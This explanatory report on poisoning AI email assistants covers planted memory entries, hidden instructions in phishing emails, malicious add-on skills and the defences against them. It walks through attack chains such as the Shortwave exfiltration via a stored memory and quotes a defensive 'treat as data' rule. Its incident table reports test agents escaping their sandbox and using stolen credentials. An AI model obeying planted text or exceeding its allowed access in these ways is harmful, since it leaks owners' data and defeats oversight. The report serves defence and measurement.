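False facts did the most damage on average, and they contain no instruction for a model to refuse. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, using the product ID it had saved earlier. The attacker's text had replaced that ID, so the agent used the right tool but deleted the wrong product. In the direct version of this case, the same model had asked for confirmation first.

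The tool call was the kind the user wanted, and a permission layer that only checks whether the assistant may delete products would have allowed it. Similarly, if the example assistant has saved the wrong email address for the accountant, it will send the tax return to a stranger when the owner asks it to send the return to the accountant. The check has to cover the name of the tool, the values in the call, and where those values came from.

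A planted instruction or false fact that has no effect at first can still work in a later session. When attackers planted instructions aimed at memory, the agents updated their memory in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. In most of the other runs, the memory had changed but no harm had occurred yet. Li and colleagues took cases where the planted text had been saved but had not worked, and gave the agent another harmless request in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, cumulative success rose from 41.0% to 85.6% for instructions saved in memory, and from 60.7% to 94.3% for false facts. The rates for skills changed much less, rising from 27.2% to 28.6% for instructions.

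Starting a new session clears conversation history but not memory, so a tester who sees no harmful action should also read what the assistant saved. Waiting doesn't help much either. When up to 20 requests came between the planting and the trigger, the success rate of false facts fell from 62.7% to 40.7% in conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% in skills.

**What the defences achieved.** Li and colleagues tried three defences on four of the models, with 450 cases for each model.

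| Defence | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Reliability rules in the agent's prompt | 21.4% |
| A classifier that marks unsafe tool results as untrusted | 19.8% |
| A monitor that checks tool results and can block unsafe writes to memory and skills | 16.4% |

The best defence roughly halved the attack success rate, to between 11.3% and 22.2% depending on the model. That isn't enough protection for an assistant with a public email address, because a stranger can send more than one email.

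*MemPoison* (2026) found that some memory entries look plausible individually and become harmful only in combination or in a particular situation. A monitor that judges each entry alone when the assistant saves it will tend to let these through, and a better classifier may not fix this.

### How easily assistants save a stranger's text

In *AgentPoison* (2024), an early study of memory poisoning, Chen, Xiang and colleagues showed that an attacker with direct access to an agent's memory or knowledge base could plant entries that steered its later behaviour. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted entries without direct access, through ordinary queries to the agent. A stranger can't normally query one person's assistant, but this attack could matter for an assistant that a whole office shares.

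In newer studies, the attacker controls only a document or an email. WhisperBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has 108 cases and tests assistants with a real mail server. On 56 held-out cases, the full attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the stages separately. When the attacker's entry concerned the assistant's actions and the model controlled its own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the entry in 6.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 97.0%. The other four models fell between 67.0% and 91.5%. Once an entry was saved, the harness loaded it for 94% to 98% of requests on a related subject and for 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. A loaded entry then affected the assistant's actions in 60% to 89% of the related cases. The models differed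 by far the most at the saving stage, so that seems the best place to intervene.

They also tried some of their successful attacks on the live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the entry in 24 of 25 attempts. These results show that the problem exists in real products, but they are little help in estimating how common it is, because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked.

The risk depends on the harness as well as the model. Dash and colleagues ran the same open-weight model in two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes. The attacker's entry reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes, which saves more readily. Hermes also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to search for it. Of the entries that reached memory, 65% influenced a later session on Hermes, compared with 17% on OpenClaw. Saving readily and loading memory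 automatically help an assistant remember its owner's habits, but they also make it easier to poison.

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested six models in November 2026 on a simulated back-office job lasting 60 sessions. With no defence, planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, 23% to 43% with four other hosted models, and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. These results are several months old, and models have improved. However, the planted texts were simple and were not designed to get round a defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

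Most items that a model saved in Motwani's test eventually caused harm, while many saved entries in Sleeper Attack stayed inactive. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Motwani counted an item as successful if it worked at any later point in the run, while Sleeper Attack's main figures cover only one later request.

### Rules for what the assistant may save

None of the following steps requires the owner to recognise a hostile email. Most of them cost some convenience.

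**The first step is to list every store the assistant can write to.** The list should include any place where it can put text that it will read again, even if nobody calls it memory. For the example assistant, the list might look like this.

| Store | How a stranger's text gets there | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The assistant opens an email | Start a new session after reading mail |
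| Saved summaries | The harness compresses a session | Leave out text from emails, or label it |
| Memory | The model decides that something is worth keeping | Accept the owner's own statements; hold the rest for review |
| Profile, standing instructions, schedule | The assistant edits a file | Let only the owner change them |
| Skills | The assistant writes up a finished task | The owner reads each one before it takes effect |
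| Drafts, files and calendar entries | The assistant copies from an email | Treat the text as a stranger's when the assistant reads it again |

Listing what the assistant keeps between sessions takes the owner some time but doesn't make the assistant less useful. If the owner can't finish the list because the vendor doesn't say what the product keeps, that lack of disclosure is itself worth knowing about.

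**2. Each store needs a rule on whether strangers' text may reach it.** Such text should almost never reach settings and skills, since their contents work as instructions and there is rarely a good reason for an email to change them. The only notable drawback is that the assistant can no longer adjust itself without help.

Memory is harder, because useful facts also arrive by email, such as a supplier's new bank account or a client's new office address. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction. Dash and colleagues recommend narrow rules that say what the assistant may store, but a rule that is too narrow makes the assistant forgetful. Two of the models Motwani tested were already so cautious that, with no defence switched on, they lacked a needed detail for 4% to 5% of requests. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, read eight genuine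 payout accounts in outside documents and saved none.

The harness should enforce the decision about what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues tried enforcing it through the prompt, and their best-optimised wording reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false behavioural memories to 6.2%. When they adapted the attack to that wording, the rate rose to 64.6%. The same prompt kept working on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a prompt rule may be worth having, but an owner can't assume it will work on a different model.

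**3. Recording where each entry came from.** The harness has to do this when it writes the entry. Otherwise, the assistant may have summarised a stranger's email in its own words, and the summary looks like the assistant's own note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that in such cases no defence based only on an entry's content or derivation history is sound, and that the origin must be fixed at the time of writing. A record of origin also lets the owner remove everything that came from one email.

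A label helps only if the model or the harness acts on it, and Motwani found enforcement by the harness more reliable. Labels that the model could merely see cut attack success to 0–1% on four models but left it at 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama 4 Maverick. When the harness enforced the labels, an entry from outside could not start an action by itself. The harness showed the owner the value and its source, and if the owner approved, it saved the value again as the owner's own statement. With enforcement, no attacks succeeded on five models and about 5% succeeded on Llama, every time because the simulated user had approved a bad request.

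With no attacker present, this arrangement reduced the share of requests completed correctly without involving the user to 86% on all six models, from between 89% and 100%. The figure was the same everywhere because each outside fact cost one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it:

$$
\text{share of requests interrupted}\approx\frac{\text{outside facts used for the first time}}{\text{requests}}=\frac{15}{105}\approx 14\%
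$$

An owner can use this to estimate how often the assistant will interrupt them. An assistant that handles invoices from new suppliers all day will interrupt often, while one that mostly deals with the same ten people will soon stop asking. However, the simulated user always knew the right answer, and a real owner might look it up in the suspicious email and give the assistant the false value.

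With labels but no enforcement, the careful models interrupted users more, completing only 70% to 75% of requests without asking. The harness periodically merged saved entries on the same topic and gave the merged entry the lower trust level. This meant the user's own answer could be treated as a stranger's text, so the model asked again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate during merging fixes this.

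**4. Review or expiry.** Review means that a person sees an outside entry before it can affect an action, so it depends on that person paying attention. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the bad requests, attack success rose to 15% on Llama but stayed at zero on the models that declined untrusted entries by themselves.

Expiry limits how long an entry can wait for its trigger, but it also deletes good facts. Motwani's entries from outside sources expired after 20 sessions. Under the enforced rules, between 1% and 7% of requests then needed a detail that was missing, though some of those details had never been saved. Expiry gives no protection before the deadline, so it works better alongside review than as a substitute for it.

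Automatic filtering is another option, and *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured its effects on ordinary conversations. A model that screened each memory as the agent retrieved it dropped only 2.2% of them, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found that the content justified dropping only two. Accuracy did not measurably fall, and token use rose by 3.0%. The questions were about past conversations, though, and losing a memory could matter more when the assistant is about to send something. Bhowmik's check on where memories came from had no drawbacks in this test, but only because every message counted as the user's own.

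**5. It is safer to separate unattended mail checking from memory writing.** Zhang and colleagues describe scheduled runs in which the assistant typically notifies the owner only when some condition holds, such as the arrival of an urgent email, so the owner may not notice that it has saved something odd. Because scheduled and foreground runs use the same memory, a stranger's text can enter memory during the half-hourly check and come back the next time the owner asks for something.

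The scheduled run should have read access to the mailbox but no way to write to a store that later sessions load automatically. It can leave a report for the owner, who decides what to save. If the memory consists of text files, the run must not have a "save to memory" tool or be able to edit those files or execute commands, since any of these would let it change the memory. Each run should start from an empty conversation, and the harness should not pass the run's report back to the assistant as if the owner had written it.

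The assistant will then learn nothing from overnight mail until its owner reads the report. Motwani's results suggest this would add roughly one exchange for each fact the owner wants to keep. For most people that is probably little extra work, because most overnight mail contains nothing the assistant needs to remember.

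## What has been seen outside the laboratory

Limiting what an assistant may read, save or do makes it less convenient, so its owner needs some idea of how likely an attack is. Public cases are better evidence of this than laboratory success rates, which measure how often an attack works once someone has decided to try it. But the reader has to distinguish between flaws that researchers showed in real products, hostile messages that security companies found in real mail, and cases where somebody lost something.

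### Flaws in real products

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak a company's internal data. Shekhar's *Prompt Injection via Email* recounts that nobody had to click a link or open an attachment. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

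EchoLeak, as Matsuoka describes it, met the five conditions for a leak. A stranger's email supplied the instruction, Copilot had access to the company's data, and the service itself sent out a request that could carry the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Matsuoka also lists ShadowLeak, a demonstration on another live service. It reportedly worked in every repeated test, and he knows of no confirmed victim.

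A case from September 2025 is closer to the example assistant. Heinzelmann and Port, in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, examined Shortwave, an email program that adds an assistant to a Gmail account. The assistant could search the mailbox, save memories about the user and, if the user had switched on web browsing, open web pages. Heinzelmann and Port, who work for the security firm ERNW, sent emails to a test account and got the assistant to do the following:

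- It told the user that a phishing email was genuine, and displayed the email's links as if they led to Shortwave's own site.
- It saved an advertisement to memory and repeated it in later answers.
- It found a sensitive message in the mailbox and put the contents into a link, so that clicking the link would have sent them to the researchers.
- It saved a memory that made it open the researchers' web page at the start of every conversation. They could then change its instructions by editing the page.

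Some attacks worked even if the user never opened the hostile email, as long as it was in the inbox when they clicked a built-in button for finding urgent mail or organising the inbox.

The memory about the web page is a stored rule triggered by the start of any conversation. Heinzelmann and Port used it to send out the contents of an email without a click when web browsing was on. They carried out the whole attack, from planting the rule to leaking the data, in a product that people were using, although they read only their own mailbox.

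A real attacker would have faced obstacles. The email had to get past Google's spam filter. Web browsing was off by default, and the assistant asked for approval before opening each page unless the user had told it to stop asking. Heinzelmann and Port guessed that users were very likely to turn browsing on and approvals off.

Shortwave confirmed the report within a day and made most of the changes the researchers proposed. It now shows users exactly what the assistant has saved to memory and displays the full address before opening a link. It also changed the model's system prompt to warn about hidden instructions. The fixes were least certain for web browsing, the only attack route that needed no click. Shortwave made browsing a paid feature, which the researchers didn't retest, and was still considering their suggestions for it when they published.

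*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, Manifold Security, found that any other extension in the user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it starts certain built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click came from a person.

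The flaw is an ordinary programming mistake. The attack requires a malicious extension on the victim's computer, but no hostile email or dormant rule. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking, because the reading then happens silently. Someone approving a browser-based assistant should therefore ask what other extensions are in the same browser.

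These flaws are weak evidence about how often attacks happen, because the people who found them were looking for them and harmed nobody. They do show that attacks worked against mailbox assistants on sale at the time, and that a user could remove some of the protection by changing a single setting.

### Hostile messages in real mail

Attackers have started to put instructions for AI assistants in their emails. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists a report dated 26 October 2026 on an invoice-fraud campaign that included such an instruction. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign, which Sublime, a seller of email protection, observed on 22 October. Most recipients were financial controllers. The emails posed as messages from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company and carried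 invoices for about $88,000, with a discount about to expire.

A person reading the email would have seen a familiar kind of fraud. The email also contained a hidden instruction for any agent that read it to forward the message and its invoice to an address that appears to be inside the target company. A rule against sending mail to outsiders would not have blocked this. The attacker only needed the assistant to get the invoice to a person or system that pays invoices, not to send out a secret or make a payment itself.

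Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent does not describe any real assistant forwarding the email.

Barracuda, another email security company, published a similar finding on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an email with a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden text for the assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as genuine or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add to its summary a false task to change a supplier's payment details.

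An assistant that can only read mail could carry out both of these, because the payload is a misleading summary and there is no tool call for a permission layer to block. The damage depends on whether the person checks the original email, or calls the supplier, before paying.

Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign it described was, and neither Mascellino nor Trent reports an assistant that obeyed. An attack could still succeed unnoticed, because a company that pays a false invoice may never connect the payment with a summary somebody read the week before.

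**Most hidden text targets security software.** Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in July 2025. Many such messages are attempts to get past a filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email of 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com and contained hidden text telling language models to classify it as harmless.

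The most common kind of "prompt injection" seen outside the laboratory is hidden text that contains no instructions. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, written for Sublime in May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott show phishing emails padded with hidden text from a real newsletter or a romance novel so that a classifier will treat them as similar to legitimate mail. They call this indirect prompt injection. Other researchers use that term for instructions in material a model retrieves, so a security company's figure for "prompt injection" may include messages that don't instruct an assistant to do anything.

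Bertiger and Wescott said that the kind of injection that makes headlines accounted for less than 1% of what they saw, and that attacks on mailbox agents were "mostly proof of concept". Their employer sells protection against these attacks and so has little reason to play them down, which makes the estimate fairly credible for its date. A month later, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a real phishing campaign that did contain hidden text meant to manipulate a model, again an AI security scanner.

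Bertiger and Wescott expected attacks on mailbox agents to remain rare until such agents became common. The October campaigns suggest that attackers aren't waiting for that, though two campaigns are too few to establish a trend.

### What Microsoft's signature counted

Even a company that can examine an enormous amount of email may have trouble counting these attacks. In September 2026, Microsoft described what happened to a signature (a search pattern) that its researchers wrote to find instructions hidden in email. The signature looked for a group of characters that most programs don't display but a model can still read.

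The first version kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis use the same characters. After the researchers excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were still harmless and came from email security gateways, mailbox providers, and people forwarding or testing such messages for research.

The signature matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The count stayed high on weekdays for about three months, peaking at 2.37 million in a day, but fell sharply every weekend.

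The researchers read a sample of the new messages and found phishing emails about business loans, with no instructions to an AI assistant. The invisible characters were there to stop filters from recognising typical loan-scam words. About 96% of the matches came from this campaign, and the rest came mainly from gateways and mailbox providers. Using the raw count as a measure of attacks on AI assistants would have wrongly suggested a sixtyfold rise overnight.

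A count of matching messages is only the first term in an estimate of harm:

$$
\text{harmful actions}=N\times p_{\text{instruction}}\times p_{\text{delivered}}\times p_{\text{obeyed}}\times p_{\text{allowed}}
$$

*N* is the number of matches. The first share is the proportion of these messages that contain an instruction for an assistant. The second is the proportion of those that reach an assistant, the third is the proportion of those that the model obeys, and the fourth is the proportion of those where the harness allows the action.

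On 9 February, there were about 1.3 million messages, and the share containing an instruction was close to zero. Microsoft read only a sample, so some of the others may have contained one. If one message in 10,000 did, that would be about 130 messages. Microsoft's other checks flagged more than 99% of all the messages, so probably few of those 130 would have reached an assistant.

The signature can also undercount, because it misses instructions hidden in other ways or not hidden at all. To interpret a security company's statistics, a reader needs to know how many of the matches a person read and what instructions, if any, those messages contained.

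### Malicious add-ons

Researchers have better counts for add-ons, because they can download a whole registry and run what they find. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026, then narrowed the set down in three steps.

1. They searched the code and written instructions for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 skills.
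2. They ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake keys and passwords, and recorded what it did. In this test, 762 showed at least one warning sign.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 make up 0.16% of the collection, or about 1 in 630. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of them. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

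One of the malicious skills, called "email", secretly copied every message to an attacker. It needed no special trigger or mistake by the model. An owner who installed it to give an assistant email access would also have given the attacker the same mail.

Some of the other public skills contained behaviour that stayed dormant until a condition was met. Liu and colleagues found undocumented behaviour in 115 of the 157, and 18.4% of the hidden features they catalogued were conditional triggers. Some of these triggers may be conditions in ordinary code rather than instructions to a model. The skills' written instructions accounted for 84.2% of the vulnerabilities, so a malware scanner that looks only at code would miss much of the malicious content.

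The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. If the same share holds for all 4,130, they missed about 78 more. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that the test never activated, so the full behaviour of those skills is unknown.

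Later studies also found malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries that flagged 620. Manual review confirmed that 400 of these were malicious, or 0.27% of all the skills scanned. Three of the registries already had their own security checks, yet they contained 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills. A registry's statement that it scans its add-ons is therefore not enough reason to install one.

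*MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from the public registry ClawHub. Most came from a few large campaigns, and 86.3% offered a harmless-looking task but required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Of 131 malicious skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 82 hid a payload behind an innocent cover story, usually to steal credentials or install something. An owner can avoid many of these skills without any special tool by refusing those that ask for further downloads from an unfamiliar source.

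Adding these counts together would be a mistake, since the studies may include the same skills. The shares from the two large scans do allow a rough estimate. If a fraction *q* of skills is malicious and an owner installs *n* of them at random, then

$$
\Pr(\text{at least one malicious skill})=1-(1-q)^n
$$

For ten skills, this is about 1.6% using Liu and colleagues' share and 2.7% using the share from *MalSkills*. These figures assume that owners install skills at random, which nobody does. A careful owner who sticks to known publishers should do better, while one who searches for a famous brand and takes the first result might do worse.

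We can't tell from any of this evidence how many people lost anything. Liu and colleagues showed that the skills were malicious by letting them steal fake credentials, and they didn't count real victims.

### Incidents with real damage

Matsuoka collects several cases in which an attack or an agent got into systems outside a laboratory. None of the cases below involved an email assistant.

| Incident | What the AI agent had to do with it | Result |
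|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q coding extension, July 2025 | An attacker got an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release | A syntax error stopped it from running; AWS revoked the credential the attacker had used and released a clean version |
| Nx software packages, August 2025 | Malware tried to make coding agents already on the computer search for sensitive files | The malware published stolen credentials through the victims' own accounts |
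| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Malware in about 323 packages added itself to a coding agent's start-up settings | A program that steals credentials ran again whenever a session started |
| OpenAI security test, July 2026 | The agent left its test network and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | It harvested credentials and accessed five datasets and some search records |
| Anthropic security test, disclosed July 2026 | A model published a malicious software package during a test | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one to get further |

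Mini Shai-Hulud is the closest of these to a stored rule. Its instructions were in a settings file, and the trigger was the start of a session. But the harness then ran an ordinary program without involving the model, so replacing the model or clearing its memory wouldn't have helped. In the Nx case, malware already on the computer used the agents as a convenient tool.

The Amazon case should worry a buyer more than its result suggests. The instruction arrived in an official update to a trusted product. No permission or review stopped it, and it failed only because the attacker made a mistake.

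In the two security tests, OpenAI and Anthropic had told their agents to attack simulated targets, and the barriers around the tests were inadequate. Neither test involved an outside attacker or a dormant rule. These incidents show what an agent with network access can do, but they are poor evidence of how an email assistant is likely to behave when its owner asks for a summary.

### Why evidence for each step isn't evidence for the whole

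Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a dormant rule led to large-scale destruction. He also found no public forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of any released model. The later findings from Microsoft, Barracuda and Sublime concern filter evasion and instructions meant to take effect immediately. None describes a dormant rule, mass deletion or a confirmed backdoor in model weights.

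Such a case needs a planted rule that survives until its trigger arrives, authority over something valuable, a failed recovery, and enough reach to affect many assistants. Researchers or attackers have achieved most of these separately, but Matsuoka rejects the inference that the whole chain has more or less happened. He grades the evidence for each step by whether it comes from a controlled experiment, a real product or a confirmed incident, and gives a whole chain the top grade only if a single real incident included every step.

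One reason is that the steps come from different systems, and an attacker may not be able to combine them into one attack. The Amazon instruction reached users through a trusted update but never ran. The settings planted by Mini Shai-Hulud ran reliably but didn't involve a model.

Another reason is arithmetical. Suppose that the *n* steps of a chain have success rates $p_1,\dots,p_n$, all measured separately but in the same system. The probability that every step succeeds in the same attempt is then only known to lie between two bounds:

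$$
\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-(n-1)\right)\ \le\ \Pr(\text{all steps})\ \le\ \min_i p_i
$$

If five steps each succeed 80% of the time, the chance that all five succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Multiplying the rates gives 33%, but this is right only if the steps succeed or fail independently. When the rates come from different systems, even the 0 to 80% range doesn't hold.

The memory experiments by Dash and colleagues show how far off an estimate can be when it combines rates from different harnesses. On OpenClaw, multiplying the rate for saving an attacker's entry (34%) by the rate for that entry influencing a later session (17%) gives about 6% for the two steps together. Multiplying OpenClaw's 34% by the 65% measured at the second step on Hermes would give 22%, which isn't true of either harness.

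The absence of a known case doesn't prove that the chain is impossible, and Matsuoka considers it technically credible. Some dormant rules may already be in assistants, undiscovered. The owner of one mailbox also faces a much shorter chain than the one Matsuoka was looking for. A leak doesn't have to reach many assistants, and even a good backup can't reverse it. Heinzelmann and Port completed this shorter chain in a single product with a few emails and a web page.

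## How much protection filters and model training give

The attack on Shortwave began with emails that the assistant should have ignored. Vendors mainly try to get assistants to ignore such emails in four ways:

- Cleaning removes text that a person couldn't see, before the model reads the message.
- A classifier, usually a small model, scores incoming text and flags or blocks anything that looks like an instruction to the assistant.
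- A warning in the assistant's standing instructions tells the model to treat emails as information only.
- Training makes the model more likely to ignore instructions in the material it reads.

Filters and model training affect only one of the five conditions for a leak, *T*, by making the model less likely to act on a stranger's words. The assistant keeps the same access, authority and outbound channels, so its owner needs to know how often these defences fail.

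### Cleaning the message

After investigating the loan-scam campaign, Microsoft recommended stripping invisible characters from an email's subject and body before any filter or AI assistant processes them. Microsoft's own filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible words, so that it checks what the recipient would see.

Removing invisible characters from email takes little computation and doesn't require judging the sender's intentions. It also forces an attacker to write instructions that the owner could notice, although this helps little when the assistant checks the mailbox unattended. A builder should probably keep the original email too, because invisible characters are rare in ordinary mail and may be worth investigating.

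An instruction in plain, visible English passes through cleaning unchanged.

### Classifiers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, one of its 2026 models, describes two classifier layers. In many of Anthropic's products, probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. In its coding product, a second classifier can block dangerous tool calls the model makes. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both layers, but an email that makes a harmful action look authorised might defeat both.

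Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave classifiers a harder test in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained the usual vocabulary of prompt injection.

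Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier published by Meta, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hostile email a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

These emails were outside what the classifiers were built to catch, so classifiers may still help against cruder attacks. But if a classifier doesn't flag an email, that is only weak evidence that the email's claims are true.

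False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a classifier catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. An owner who receives 100 emails a day would get about one false alarm a day and one alert about a real attack every three or four months. Most people would stop reading the alerts long before a real attack was flagged. If the classifier deleted flagged emails instead of sending alerts, the owner would lose about a hundred genuine emails for each attack it stopped.

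### Warnings in the assistant's instructions

A warning in the prompt is easy to add, but it relies on the same model the attacker is trying to mislead. Reco, a security vendor, describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 worked with customer records. Its instructions were to treat the contents of records as data, never follow instructions inside them, and flag any it found. It followed a planted instruction anyway and looked up another company's sales information. This is one case, reported by a company that sells security products, so it shows that such a warning can fail but not how often. In the Sleeper Attack benchmark, reliability rules in the prompt reduced successful attacks by about a third.

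Naming the forbidden action may work better than a general warning. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios with no attacker, in which a colleague's email asked for both an internal task that the owner had authorised and a message to an outsider that the owner had not authorised. The table shows how often each model contacted the outsider.

| Model | Owner only says what is allowed | Owner also says that outside messages need approval |
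|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

An owner who writes "ask me before emailing anyone outside the company" will therefore probably prevent some honest mistakes, but the experiment can't show whether the instruction would stop someone trying to get round it. The rule is simple enough that the harness could also enforce it, whether or not the model understood it.

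### Training the model

Model training has made the most progress of the four. In LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's public challenge, people wrote attacks against an email assistant and adapted them as they went. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian later tested 4,300 of these attacks, embedded in harmless emails, on two open-weight models. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta's researchers and their colleagues had trained to resist prompt injection. Neither model sent an unauthorised email.

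The test used a fixed set of attacks that nobody had adapted to either model. It also showed a drawback of the training. The researchers had asked both models to summarise the emails and report suspicious content, and Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks while SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. Ignoring an attack is safer than obeying it, but if the model doesn't report the attack, the owner doesn't learn about the attempt.

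SecAlign also did worse than Llama on the paired business emails, so training against one kind of attack evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement about authority in general. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authorisation, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. Both models replied almost as often to the neutral versions, so the main problem was their poor judgement of what the user had delegated, rather than the false claim. The assistant's standing instructions told it to act without asking when action was appropriate, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training had assumed a simpler rule.

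The most detailed recent comparison is in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents, conducted the tests using a benchmark it built with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks because they worked on many models. The harms include leaking private data, destroying data and making payments.

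Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Of the other companies' models tested, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan switched off Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection but left its standard blocking classifiers on. Anthropic understands that the other models ran on their developers' public services, possibly with safeguards of their own.

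Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the successor's card, which has a section on prompt injection.

The success rate of attacks depends heavily on how the model is used. With 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools. None of these categories covers only email, but the tool figure is the closest match for the example assistant, which calls tools to search and send mail. An assistant that opens a webmail page and clicks buttons is closer to the 4.1%. This is a reason to prefer the product that calls tools when choosing between two built on the same model.

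Earlier results for Anthropic's models varied even more with the setting and the number of attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
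| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10; 4.8% after 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10; 1.0% after 15 |

Models have clearly improved, but the rows for Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1 come from different sets of attacks, so the ratio between them isn't a precise measure of the improvement. Scores can also shift when a benchmark is expanded. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's later card gives 4.8% for the same model on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Other changes in the test conditions may explain some of the difference, but a model's score can evidently get worse without any change to the model.

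### Reading a vendor's number

A vendor may quote only the single-attempt rate. If *p* is that rate, averaged over all scenarios, and the attacker doesn't learn from failures, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts on the same scenario has an upper limit:

$$
\Pr(\text{success within }k\text{ attempts})\le 1-(1-p)^k
$$

For Opus 4.5, the limit is 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100, while the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap grows because some scenarios are much harder than others, and repeating an attack that never works doesn't help. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed the limit. If an assistant receives 100 hostile emails, a quoted success rate of 0.5% per attempt allows up to a 39% chance that at least one will succeed.

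An attacker can also send one email to many people. Anthropic gives the example of a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, about one of the assistants would obey. The risk to each owner is small, but the attack may still be worthwhile for the attacker.

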